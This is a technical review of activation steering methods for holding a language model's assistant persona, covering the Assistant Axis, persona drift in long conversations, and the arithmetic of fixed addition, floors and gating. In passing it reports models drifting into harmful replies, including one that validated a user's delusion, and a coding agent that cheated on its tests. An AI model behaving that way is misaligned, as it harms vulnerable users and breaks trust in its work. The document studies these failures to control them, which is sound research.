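# Fixed, Capped and Conditional Activation Steering for Holding a Language Model's Assistant Persona

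## What activation steering and an assistant persona are

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters it learned in training. Researchers have used it to make models more or less sycophantic, more truthful, or more willing to refuse requests. A newer use is to keep a chatbot in its usual character. Models like Llama and Qwen normally answer as a helpful AI assistant, but they can drift from that character over a long conversation. Steering can apply the edit all the time, only past some threshold, or only when something has visibly gone wrong. Researchers don't yet know which of these best preserves the assistant character, or how much each one harms everything else the model does.

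### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a series of layers (64 in Qwen 3 32B, 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). After the last layer, it converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

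The residual stream is the vector that passes up through the model's layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have written. What a layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. Steering works because later layers read a vector added partway up the stack just as they would read the output of an earlier layer.

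An activation is what the stream holds at one layer for one token. The attention part of every layer copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so an edit to one token's activation can affect the activations of later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, for example, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to the hundred positions before it (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*).

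### Directions and how to find them

Many traits seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. A direction is a vector of length one, and the projection of an activation onto it is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In two dimensions, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (5, 10), the projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Geometrically, the projection is how far along the direction the activation lies, measured by dropping a perpendicular from the activation to the line through the origin in that direction. If the direction captures a trait, the projection measures how strongly the trait is present at that token, and the rest of the activation doesn't affect it.

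Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real activations have thousands of entries, and in a space of 5,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.01 or −0.01. Even a moderate similarity is therefore much larger than would be expected by chance.

The usual recipe for finding a direction is subtraction. Collect one set of responses that show the trait and another set that don't, record the activations, average each set, and take the difference. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) has it in one line:

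$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} a_i$$

where the $b_j$ are activations from the set with the wanted behavior and the $a_i$ are activations from the set without it. Averaging does most of the work here. If both sets answer the same questions, then topic and grammar roughly cancel, and what survives is whatever differs consistently between them. That is also the weakness of the method, since subtraction can't separate the trait from anything else that happens to travel with it. If the malicious answers in a sample are also shorter, some of the "malice" direction is really shortness.

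Researchers guard against this mostly through their choice of examples. An early method called Activation Addition used a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition uses many, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. Using more pairs reduces the effect of accidental differences in any one pair. Filtering the responses also helps. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted a model once to bring out a persona, such as *evil*, and once to suppress it. A second model scored every response from 0 to 100 on how well it expressed the intended persona and on whether it made sense, and only responses that passed on both counts went into the averages.

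### Why a chatbot has a default character

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, including novels, interviews, forum threads and code. Much of that text involves people, and the model can better predict what a person will do next if it has some representation of that person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. By the end of pre-training, it can produce a very large number of different characters.

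One of those characters can be an assistant. Given a transcript between a user and an "Assistant", a pre-trained model will write the Assistant's next line, which already makes it a crude chatbot. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that those lines become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. On this account, post-training refines a character the model could already write. Marks and his co-authors say they are unsure how complete this explanation is.

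There is decent evidence that models learn personas during pre-training, before post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at successive points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of the run. Directions from pre-training could still steer the finished chatbot, so post-training had not overwritten them.

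The assistant persona also partly persists when the model plays a role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, into thousands of features and compared them when the model answered normally, played an assigned role and wrote a story. The role-play personas kept a core of the assistant's features, but the story characters did not. The study tested only four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), so how much of the core survives may well vary with the role. Still, the result suggests that being the assistant comes in degrees, which is a useful property for measuring distance from it.

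### How Lu and colleagues located the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, set out to do that measuring in three models with openly available weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (The last number in each name is the parameter count in billions.)

The researchers began with a list of 275 roles, such as *editor*, *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, drafted with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. The researchers then combined each prompt with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role. To get another 1,200 for the default assistant, they asked each model the same questions once with no system prompt and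 four times with neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself".

Models don't always play along, so a judge model (gpt-4.1-mini) graded each response:

- 0 if the model refused to answer
- 1 if it said it couldn't be the role but offered related help
- 2 if it still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes
- 3 if it was fully in character

The researchers discarded responses scored 0 or 1. They kept the 2s and 3s separate, so that *robot*, for example, could have both a "somewhat robot" and a "fully robot" vector, and they dropped any role with fewer than ten responses in both groups. They then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining responses. Each average is a role vector. This gave 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

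To see how these points were arranged, they ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Four of these directions, or components, covered 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma, eight did in Qwen and nineteen in Llama. The later components were hard to interpret and differed between models, but the first looked much the same in all three, with characters like *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* at one end and *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* at the other. The roles' positions on this first component correlated above 0.92 between any two of the models.

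That analysis did not include the default assistant's activations, so projecting them onto the components afterwards was a fair test. Lu and colleagues found that on the first component, the assistant was only 3% of the way in from the edge of the range that the roles covered. On each of the next nine, it was at least 27% in from either edge.

The Assistant Axis is defined directly as the mean default activation minus the mean of all the fully in-character role vectors, computed separately at every layer. This is the same subtraction method described earlier, applied to the assistant and the other roles. The axis's cosine similarity to the first principal component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer.

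A similarity of 0.71 means the two directions are about 45 degrees apart, so they are related but not identical. Subtraction always returns some direction, meaningful or not, so it matters that a second method found a related direction without any information about which responses came from the assistant. Lu and colleagues recommend subtraction for other models because the first component may not correspond to the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three models, it did not clearly do so.

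The axis does not depend much on the exact list of roles. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their version had a similarity of 0.964 to the published one, about the same as the similarity between two runs of their own smaller procedure. Language matters far more, so the published Assistant Axis strictly describes only the English-speaking assistant. When they repeated the extraction in 30 other languages, similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili.

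### Is a persona really a straight line?

A single axis probably doesn't capture the assistant persona entirely. Lu and colleagues call the assumption that the assistant corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed". Some of the character may be represented nonlinearly, and some may be in the weights without ever showing up as a position along the axis. A single number also leaves out important differences between characters. In their data, *angel* and *demon* lie at a similar distance from the assistant, though the demon is presumably more ready to help with a harmful request.

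*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) provides some direct evidence of curvature. It collected activations for about 2,000 personas in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested which measure of distance best predicts similar behavior. Given one persona and two others, one that behaves like it and one that doesn't, the similar one should be nearer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this held 62.1% of the time for straight-line distance and 68.2% for distance along a curved surface fitted to the data. Guessing would score 50%, so straight-line distance achieves about two thirds of the curved measure's improvement over chance. That seems good enough for steering, though straight lines probably work better for small corrections than for large pushes, which can move an activation off the surface into regions that match no real persona.

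Lu and colleagues' results are also limited to three non-frontier models, which either lacked reasoning training or ran with their reasoning mode off.

### Three ways to steer and two things to measure

Fixed addition adds the same multiple of a direction to every steered token's activation, regardless of its current projection onto that direction. Capping changes an activation only when its projection is on the wrong side of a threshold, and moves the projection to that threshold. Conditional steering applies an edit only when a separate test, called a gate, triggers it.

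Capping is in a sense a form of conditional steering, and Lu and colleagues, who introduced capping along the Assistant Axis, describe it that way. But a cap checks the same projection that it edits, one token at a time, whereas a gate can use any signal and can switch on steering for a whole reply. It helps to distinguish the two because they can fail in different ways.

A good steering method should keep the model close to its assistant character while disturbing ordinary behavior as little as possible. Each goal is easy to meet alone, since leaving the model unsteered causes no disturbance and pushing it hard enough toward the assistant end prevents drift, though the model may then be of little use. Anthropic's summary of the Assistant Axis work explains that capping was developed because constant steering toward the assistant could reduce jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's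 safeguards) but risked hurting the model's capabilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests this trade-off by placing each steering setting on a frontier between behavior and capability. Comparing two methods at a single strength each is not very informative, because the one that looks safer may simply be applying stronger steering.

Both quantities are hard to measure. Closeness has to be judged from the replies, because steering directly changes the obvious measure, the projection onto the Assistant Axis. A cap guarantees a high projection at the layer where it acts, whether or not the replies improve. Disturbance is even harder to measure. Benchmarks in mathematics or general knowledge detect a loss of skill, but ordinary behavior also includes tone and playing a part when a user asks for one. If a user wants a pirate for a children's story and the model talks like one, the assistant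 persona has not failed, even though the projection may well have dropped.

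## How models leave the assistant character in long conversations

A model that drifts out of its assistant character over fifty turns needs a different correction from one that leaves it suddenly after a single message. The evidence, much of it from simulated conversations, suggests sudden shifts more than gradual drift, though the results depend on what researchers measure.

### Fifteen turns with a simulated user

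Lu and colleagues tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama in conversations where another AI model (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5) played the human user. The conversations covered four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like discussion of personal troubles, and the nature of AI. For each domain, the researchers wrote five user characters, and Kimi K2 drafted twenty topics per character. One coding user is a Berkeley student whose homework simulation accepts every step it proposes. One user in the therapy-like conversations is a graduate student who feels paralyzed by minor feedback from an advisor. Each pairing of a user-playing model with a tested model produced 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models had no system prompt.

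The researchers averaged the activations over each reply, then over all conversations that had reached the same turn, and projected the result onto the Assistant Axis. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's range. In therapy-like talk and discussions of AI consciousness, they ended up much further from the assistant. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. Llama drifted most when discussing AI, while Gemma also drifted somewhat on writing, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices.

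These results are better evidence of which subjects cause drift than of how often it happens. The simulated user had instructions to play a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior", and most people don't use chatbots for that purpose. Human readers did check that the transcripts sounded natural. The curves are also averages, so a few conversations could have dropped sharply while many barely changed. Not all of the low values came from a decline, because some therapy and philosophy conversations started low when Lu and colleagues repeated the measurement with the first principal component in place of the axis.

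Earlier work on drift studied characters assigned by a system prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found significant drift from these characters within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the model pays less attention to the prompt as the conversation grows. Their remedy, split-softmax, increases the prompt's share of attention by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which compares the timing and content of persona reminders, cites later findings that models stop following such constraints over many turns and return to their default way of responding. An assigned character therefore tends to give way to the default assistant, but Lu and colleagues saw models drift away from the assistant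 itself. Their models had no system prompt, so fading attention to one can't explain that drift.

### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that summarize a text's meaning. They fitted two ridge regressions (linear fits that keep the coefficients small to avoid overfitting) to these embeddings, one to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis and one to predict how far that reply would move from the previous one.

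The message predicted the position well, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) of 0.53 to 0.77, depending on the model. It barely predicted the change, with an R² of about 0.10.

Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical how-tos kept models close to the assistant character. Models moved away from it when users pressed them to reflect on their own processes, demanded that they describe their experiences, asked for writing in a specific voice, or disclosed emotional vulnerability.

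Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. That seems right, but the low figure for change is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Suppose a model had no memory at all, so that its position $p_t$ depended only on the latest message $m_t$ plus some noise:

$$p_t = f(m_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad p_t - p_{t-1} = f(m_t) - f(m_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

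The change then depends on two messages, and the regression includes only one of them. If the noise is independent from turn to turn, and the positions that consecutive messages call for have correlation $\rho$, the latest message explains this share of the change:

$$\frac{R^2(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-\rho R^2)}$$

If the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position (R² = 0.65) and consecutive messages are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), then in a model without memory the message would explain about a third of the variance in the change in position. If consecutive messages resemble each other, as they do when someone spends an hour on one problem, $\rho$ might be 0.5, and the share falls to 12%. The observed R² of 0.10 for the change is therefore roughly what a model without memory would produce. But it doesn't rule memory out, because the previous position was not one of the inputs. History can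 also affect position through the messages themselves, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. By turn ten the user is responding to nine earlier replies, and if those replies have become intimate, the next message will probably be intimate too.

In one case study, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background lowered the projection, while questions about how a hobby trader might do research raised it. After enough of these ordinary research questions, Qwen was back in the assistant's range. The user then asked about getting a fake passport. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions but refused this one in half of the reruns, so its behavior had only partly recovered. This is a single conversation, but it suggests that earlier turns can still affect a model's behavior when the projection looks normal.

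The regression is fairly encouraging for steering that looks only at the current token. If the latest message determines the model's position, such a correction can act when the conversation turns to the model's inner life and stop when the user returns to spreadsheets, without keeping a record of earlier messages. A gate could also use the user's message to predict a low projection before the reply begins. Waiting for a steady downward trend looks less promising, since a single message can cause most of the movement.

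Tracking history could still provide information that the projection doesn't capture, such as whether the user asked for the character, or whether an innocent-looking question continues a harmful thread. A cap acts on individual tokens, but Lu and colleagues' positions are averages over whole replies, so they don't show how much the projection varies from token to token.

### Distance from the assistant is not harm

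Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether drift from the assistant character makes harmful replies more likely. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. They paired each of the 2,750 first turns with all 440 harmful questions. The further the first turn was from the assistant character, the more often harmful replies followed, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

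Squaring those correlations gives 0.15 to 0.27, so the first-turn position accounts for about a sixth to a quarter of the variation in harm. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has moved toward. The *demon* role led to harmful replies more often than the equally distant *angel*. First turns close to the assistant very rarely led to harm. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that leaving the assistant character makes it possible, but not certain, that a model will take on harmful traits. A steering method that pulls every distant character back toward the assistant will therefore also suppress characters like the angel, with little gain in safety.

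The experiment also can't show that restoring the projection would restore good behavior. The role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful question was asked, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful reply. Testing whether the low projection itself contributed to the harmful reply requires intervening on the activations.

But harm can also follow drift that nobody requested. In another of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a user became convinced they had discovered something about AI sentience and mentioned that their relatives were worried. Qwen, which had by then drifted far from the assistant character, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

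### Drift in real coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations in *CONTEXTECHO*. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly software engineering, in which people worked with a coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Their main comparison of models used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

The researchers copied the session up to some point, added an unrelated question to the copy, recorded the answer and threw the copy away, so no question could affect the session itself. The main test used five questions about the model's own relation to code, such as which programming language was its favorite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0, for a plain personal opinion, to 3, for a typical assistant's disclaimer that it has no favorites. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless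 filler of the same length. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

Of the 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.83, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.1 were close to zero. Neither a model's developer nor whether it had reasoning training predicted the size of the gap. Newer models varied just as widely. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16, and GPT-6 had almost none.

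Across all 57 sessions, the gap declined slightly from beginning to end, so the drift did not build up over the session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25, which is about three user turns at this session's average of about eight steps per turn.

Compaction, in which an agent's software replaces a long history with a summary to save space, didn't help either. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 range that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. If drift appears within a few turns and persists after compaction, restarting or shortening sessions on a schedule is probably not a substitute for correcting the model.

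Despite this drift, the models mostly still identified themselves as AI. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was only 0.09 on questions such as "Are you a person?", compared with 0.61 on questions about code. Questions about arithmetic or capital cities produced essentially no gap. The absolute size of the drift is uncertain. With Claude Sonnet 5 answering, the average gap over all 57 sessions was about 0.17 according to the main judge, but below zero according to another of the five judges. The judges did agree on which models drifted more.

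In the comparison of 23 models, every model was continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so some may have been copying Claude's conversational style. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions produced about the same shift. The shift therefore seems to come from exposure to this kind of material in general, and the particular events of a session seem to matter little.

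### A short reminder that works almost too well

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift with text alone. Their "anchor" is a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted once before the test question. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then demonstrates a one-line answer to a request for a computer command. The scores for four Claude models, averaged over 12 points in the long session, were:

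| Model | After filler | After the real session | After the session and the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

The anchor overshoots, raising Opus 4.1's score by almost two points, far above its usual level, even though the model had not drifted. This counts as a success on a scale where 3 is best, but it is a failure if the anchor is meant to leave ordinary behavior alone. The test also makes the anchor look more effective than it is, because the model is asked for a preference right after reading in the reminder that it has none.

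Some controls help separate these effects. With Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 without any insertion and 2.91 with the anchor. An exchange with the same structure, but about converting units and with no mention of persona, raised it to 2.00. So about a third of the improvement came from inserting any short, disciplined exchange, and the rest from the anchor's content. Stating the instructions twice, once before the session and again just before the question, scored slightly higher than the anchor, at 2.99.

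The anchor's effect lasts. In Sonnet 4.5, all five answers still scored 3 after twenty further turns of routine coding talk. The anchor also works on closed models, whose activations outsiders can't edit. It is therefore a useful baseline for activation steering, which needs to do better than a simple reminder to justify the extra work.

### Why coding looks safe in one study and not in the other

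Models drifted least when discussing code in Lu and colleagues' conversations, but most models drifted in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since both studies included Qwen 3 32B. Its projection stayed in the assistant's range when simulated users asked it about code, but after real coding sessions it had an average drift gap of 0.47, and the gap was positive in all 57 sessions. Conversation length doesn't explain the difference either, at least for the Claude models that drifted within the first few turns.

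Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they measured. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was answering coding questions. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question, a kind of message that Lu and colleagues report pulls a model away from the assistant character. The question alone can't produce the gap between coding and filler conversations, because the models answered the same question after both. But a coding history could make a model readier to answer that question in the first person without making its coding replies any less assistant-like. Lu and colleagues did not design their coding conversations to reveal such an effect.

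The judge's scores and the axis projection also seem to measure different things. Ding and colleagues measured how far Qwen's projection after a real session fell short of its projection with no history, then added 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times that difference back at layer 32, at every token. The projection recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24. Restoring the projection is therefore not enough to restore the persona, since a model can still talk about its favorite language afterward. The experiment covered only one model and one layer and didn't check whether the steered text stayed fluent, so it doesn't show that the axis is irrelevant to this kind of drift.

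*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) also distinguishes a character that the conversation still describes from one that the model is still playing. In one example, an agent that had been chatting on Discord as "Paul" responded to a greeting as if Paul were someone else and said it could not talk to the user there. When the user objected, it appeared to return to the role.

These results suggest that the two accounts of coding are compatible, since a model can stay in the assistant's range while it works and still answer a personal question differently afterward. Projecting ordinary replies from late in a long agent session onto the axis would test this more directly.

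### When both speakers are models

A human user can bring a model back to the assistant character by asking for something practical. When two models talk to each other, each responds to the other's latest message, so a small shift in either could grow as the conversation continues.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. Each model debated a copy of itself and then some of the other models. The researchers turned every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected the manner of the reply more than its subject.

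Debates between copies of the same model started out alike across models and then separated, with each model ending in its own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like. The regions are broad, and a model's end point still varies with the topic, but each region was distinguishable from its nearest neighbor. The same pattern appeared when the models had neutral roles instead of opposing sides.

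To measure how much one model pulls another, they used a projection. Let $s_A$ be where model A ends when it debates itself, $s_B$ the same for model B, and $m$ where A ends when it debates B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 if A doesn't move toward B's usual end point and 1 if it goes the whole way. Claude Haiku moved least, with an average of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67. Models also picked up each other's habits. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same.

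In one debate, Claude Opus ended up writing lines like "Stillness shared". Ko and Geiping relate this kind of behavior to Anthropic's earlier finding that Claude Opus 4, when talking to itself, usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". In another debate, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite thanked and complimented each other until there was almost no content left.

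Steering toward the assistant may not prevent a loop of compliments, because warmth and agreement are part of how assistants normally talk. The loop may exaggerate the assistant persona rather than depart from it. Ko and Geiping's embeddings represent the text, not the activations, so they can't show where these end states fall on the Assistant Axis. The study also didn't test steering, which leaves open whether adding a vector, capping a projection or using a gate would keep two models from settling into such a state.

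## What each form of steering does to a single activation

Some of the comparison needs only arithmetic. For one token at one layer, we can calculate how far each kind of edit moves a drifted activation and how far it moves one that needed no correction. The formulas also clear up a confusion over the word "capping", which two of the main papers on the subject use for opposite operations.

### The formulas

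Let $h$ be an activation, $v$ a direction of length one and $p = v \cdot h$ the projection. Every edit considered here adds some multiple $c$ of the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v, \qquad p \leftarrow p + c$$

The projection changes by $c$ because $v \cdot v = 1$, and the part of the activation at right angles to $v$ does not change. The methods differ only in the rule for setting $c$.

| Form | Amount added, $c$ | New projection |
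|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | $s$ | $p + s$ |
| Floor | $\max(0, \tau - p)$ | $\max(p, \tau)$ |
| Ceiling | $-\max(0, p - \tau)$ | $\min(p, \tau)$ |
| Clamping to a value $k$ | $k - p$ | $k$ |
| Gated addition | $s$ if the gate is on, otherwise 0 | $p + s$ or $p$ |

The first three rows follow *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026), which steered a coding agent away from cheating on its tests.

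The simplest gate tests whether $p$ is below $\tau$. Some gates check the prompt once and keep the result for the whole reply. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) studies gates that also use feedback accumulated over earlier tokens.

### Why a cap on the Assistant Axis is a floor

Lu and colleagues define activation capping as

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection. Suppose $\tau$ is 8.65. A token at 10 gives min(1.35, 0) = 0, so nothing happens. A token at 4 gives min(−4.65, 0) = −4.65, and subtracting a negative multiple of $v$ raises the projection to 8.65. The "cap" is therefore a floor. This makes sense because the Assistant Axis points toward the assistant, so drift shows up as a low value. Lu and colleagues note that replacing min with max gives the opposite operation, a ceiling.

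Meek and colleagues use a direction that points toward cheating, so their "cap" is a ceiling, and they call the other operation a floor. The two are mathematically equivalent, because reversing the direction flips the sign of every projection and turns a floor at $\tau$ into a ceiling at $-\tau$. Usage of "clamping" also varies, with some papers using it for a one-sided limit and others for setting the projection to one value at every token.

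A floor is a conditional edit because it changes the activation only when the projection $p$ is below the threshold $\tau$, and the size of the change is the shortfall, $\max(0, \tau - p)$. Gated addition can use the same test, but the amount it adds is fixed in advance. Meek and colleagues put a fixed vector with an on-off gate in their simplest class of steering methods, along with plain addition, because its size doesn't depend on the current activation. Their next class contains edits that scale with the projection. A floor combines this scaling with a gate like the one in the simplest class.

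### A worked example

Suppose that in ordinary conversation, the projections of a model's tokens follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. One token has drifted to 4, three standard deviations below the mean. Only about one ordinary token in 740 falls that low. The developer wants to raise the token's projection to at least 8.65, the 25th percentile of ordinary tokens.

Fixed addition needs $s = 4.65$ to do this, and it moves every ordinary token by 4.65 as well. The average ordinary token ends up at 14.65, higher than about 99% of tokens in the unsteered model.

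A floor at 8.65 also moves the drifted token by 4.65, but it leaves three quarters of ordinary tokens alone. The rest move only as far as the threshold. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average move is

$$\sigma\left[\varphi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)\right], \qquad z = \frac{\tau - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below $z$. Here $z$ is −0.675, so the average is 2 × (0.318 − 0.675 × 0.25), or about 0.30. Fixed addition moves the average ordinary token more than fifteen times as far for the same effect on the drifted one.

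Gated addition falls between fixed addition and the floor. If the gate turns on below 8.65 and adds 4.65, it changes the same quarter of ordinary tokens as the floor, but the average move is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. It also creates a jump at the threshold. A token at 8.6 moves to 13.25, higher than about 95% of ordinary unsteered tokens, while a token at 8.7 doesn't move. A floor has no such jump because its edit shrinks to zero at the threshold.

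| Edit | Drifted token ends at | Ordinary tokens touched | Average move of an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition of 4.65 | 8.65 | all | 4.65 |
| Gated addition of 4.65, gate at 8.65 | 8.65 | 25% | 1.16 |
| Floor at 8.65 | 8.65 | 25% | 0.30 |
| Clamping to 8.65 | 8.65 | all | 1.95 |
| Floor at 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Clamping to 10 | 10 | all | 1.60 |

The floor's advantage depends heavily on the threshold. At $\tau = 10$ the floor changes the activation at half of all ordinary tokens, and the average move rises to about 0.80. This may be the more realistic case, because Lu and colleagues' threshold was close to the average projection of an assistant response, which corresponds to 10 in this example rather than 8.65. They also chose a 25th percentile, but their sample mixed assistant responses with role-play.

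Gated addition can do better than the table shows, because its gate and its target don't need to be the same number. If the gate is set at 6 and the addition stays at 4.65, the drifted token still ends at 8.65, but the gate turns on for only 2.3% of ordinary tokens, and the average move falls to 0.11, about a third of the floor's. Combining the gate with the floor, so that any token below 6 rises to exactly 8.65, reduces the average move to 0.08. However, a gate at 6 leaves a token that has drifted to 6.5 uncorrected. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how far tokens drift in practice, which can't be determined from this arithmetic.

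Fixed addition also corrects the worst cases least well. A token at 2 reaches only 6.65, while a floor raises it to 8.65. To guarantee a minimum, the developer would have to choose $s$ for the most extreme drift they expected and apply that push to every token.

None of these rules distinguishes requested role-play from unwanted drift, so a floor raises the projection in both cases. A gate could avoid this only by using a signal other than the projection.

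### In what sense a floor is the smallest edit

A floor makes the smallest change to an activation, in any direction, that guarantees a projection of at least $\tau$. Suppose an edit $\delta$ raises the projection from $p$ to $\tau$, so that $v \cdot \delta = \tau - p$. Since $v$ has length one, $v \cdot \delta$ can't exceed the length of $\delta$, so the edit must be at least $\tau - p$ long. A floor moves the activation straight along $v$, so its edit is exactly that long. Control theory uses the same rule to keep a machine's commands within safe limits. *PoSafeNet* (2026) derives it for that purpose and notes that commands already within the limits pass through unchanged.

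"Smallest" here means shortest in ordinary distance, which may not be what matters to the model. Meek and colleagues instead measure an edit against the natural spread of activations. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of unsteered activations, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together, an edit of size $c$ along $v$ has length

$$|c|\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

This measures the edit in standard deviations of the projection among activations that are alike in every other respect, which can be much stricter than using the overall standard deviation. In the example, a push of 4.65 is 2.3 overall standard deviations. But if the rest of the activation already predicts 75% of the variance in the projection, the remaining standard deviation is only 1, and the same push is 4.65 standard deviations. Fixed addition would then create activations that the model almost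 never produces by itself. The square root is the same for every edit along a given direction, so this measure doesn't change the ranking in the table. It matters more when comparing edits along different directions.

Meek and colleagues give three reasons to expect capping to do less damage than addition. Its edits are small, they affect only some tokens, and they make the resulting activations more predictable by reducing their variation. But reducing variation could also do damage. The floor at 8.65 lowers the standard deviation of ordinary projections from 2 to about 1.6, the floor at 10 lowers it to about 1.2, and clamping removes the variation entirely. If later layers use that variation, for example to separate a warm reply from a technical one, a floor destroys some information that fixed addition preserves. Adding the same vector to every token's activation doesn't change the distances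 between them, and later layers might treat it as a constant offset. Comparing the methods by average move therefore makes fixed addition look somewhat worse than it is.

### Addition and clamping while the vector is learned

The Assistant Axis comes from subtracting averages, so there is no training involved. Other steering vectors come from optimization, where a training program adjusts the vector until the steered model produces the desired text. In that case the form of the edit can affect how well the vector learns. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, a paper from May, analyzed this for addition and clamping. They write the two edits as

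$$h + \alpha v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h + \alpha v - \hat{v}\,(\hat{v} \cdot h), \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $v$ can have any length, and the program learns both $v$ and the strength $\alpha$. The clamping version replaces the activation's projection onto $v$ with $\alpha\lVert v \rVert$.

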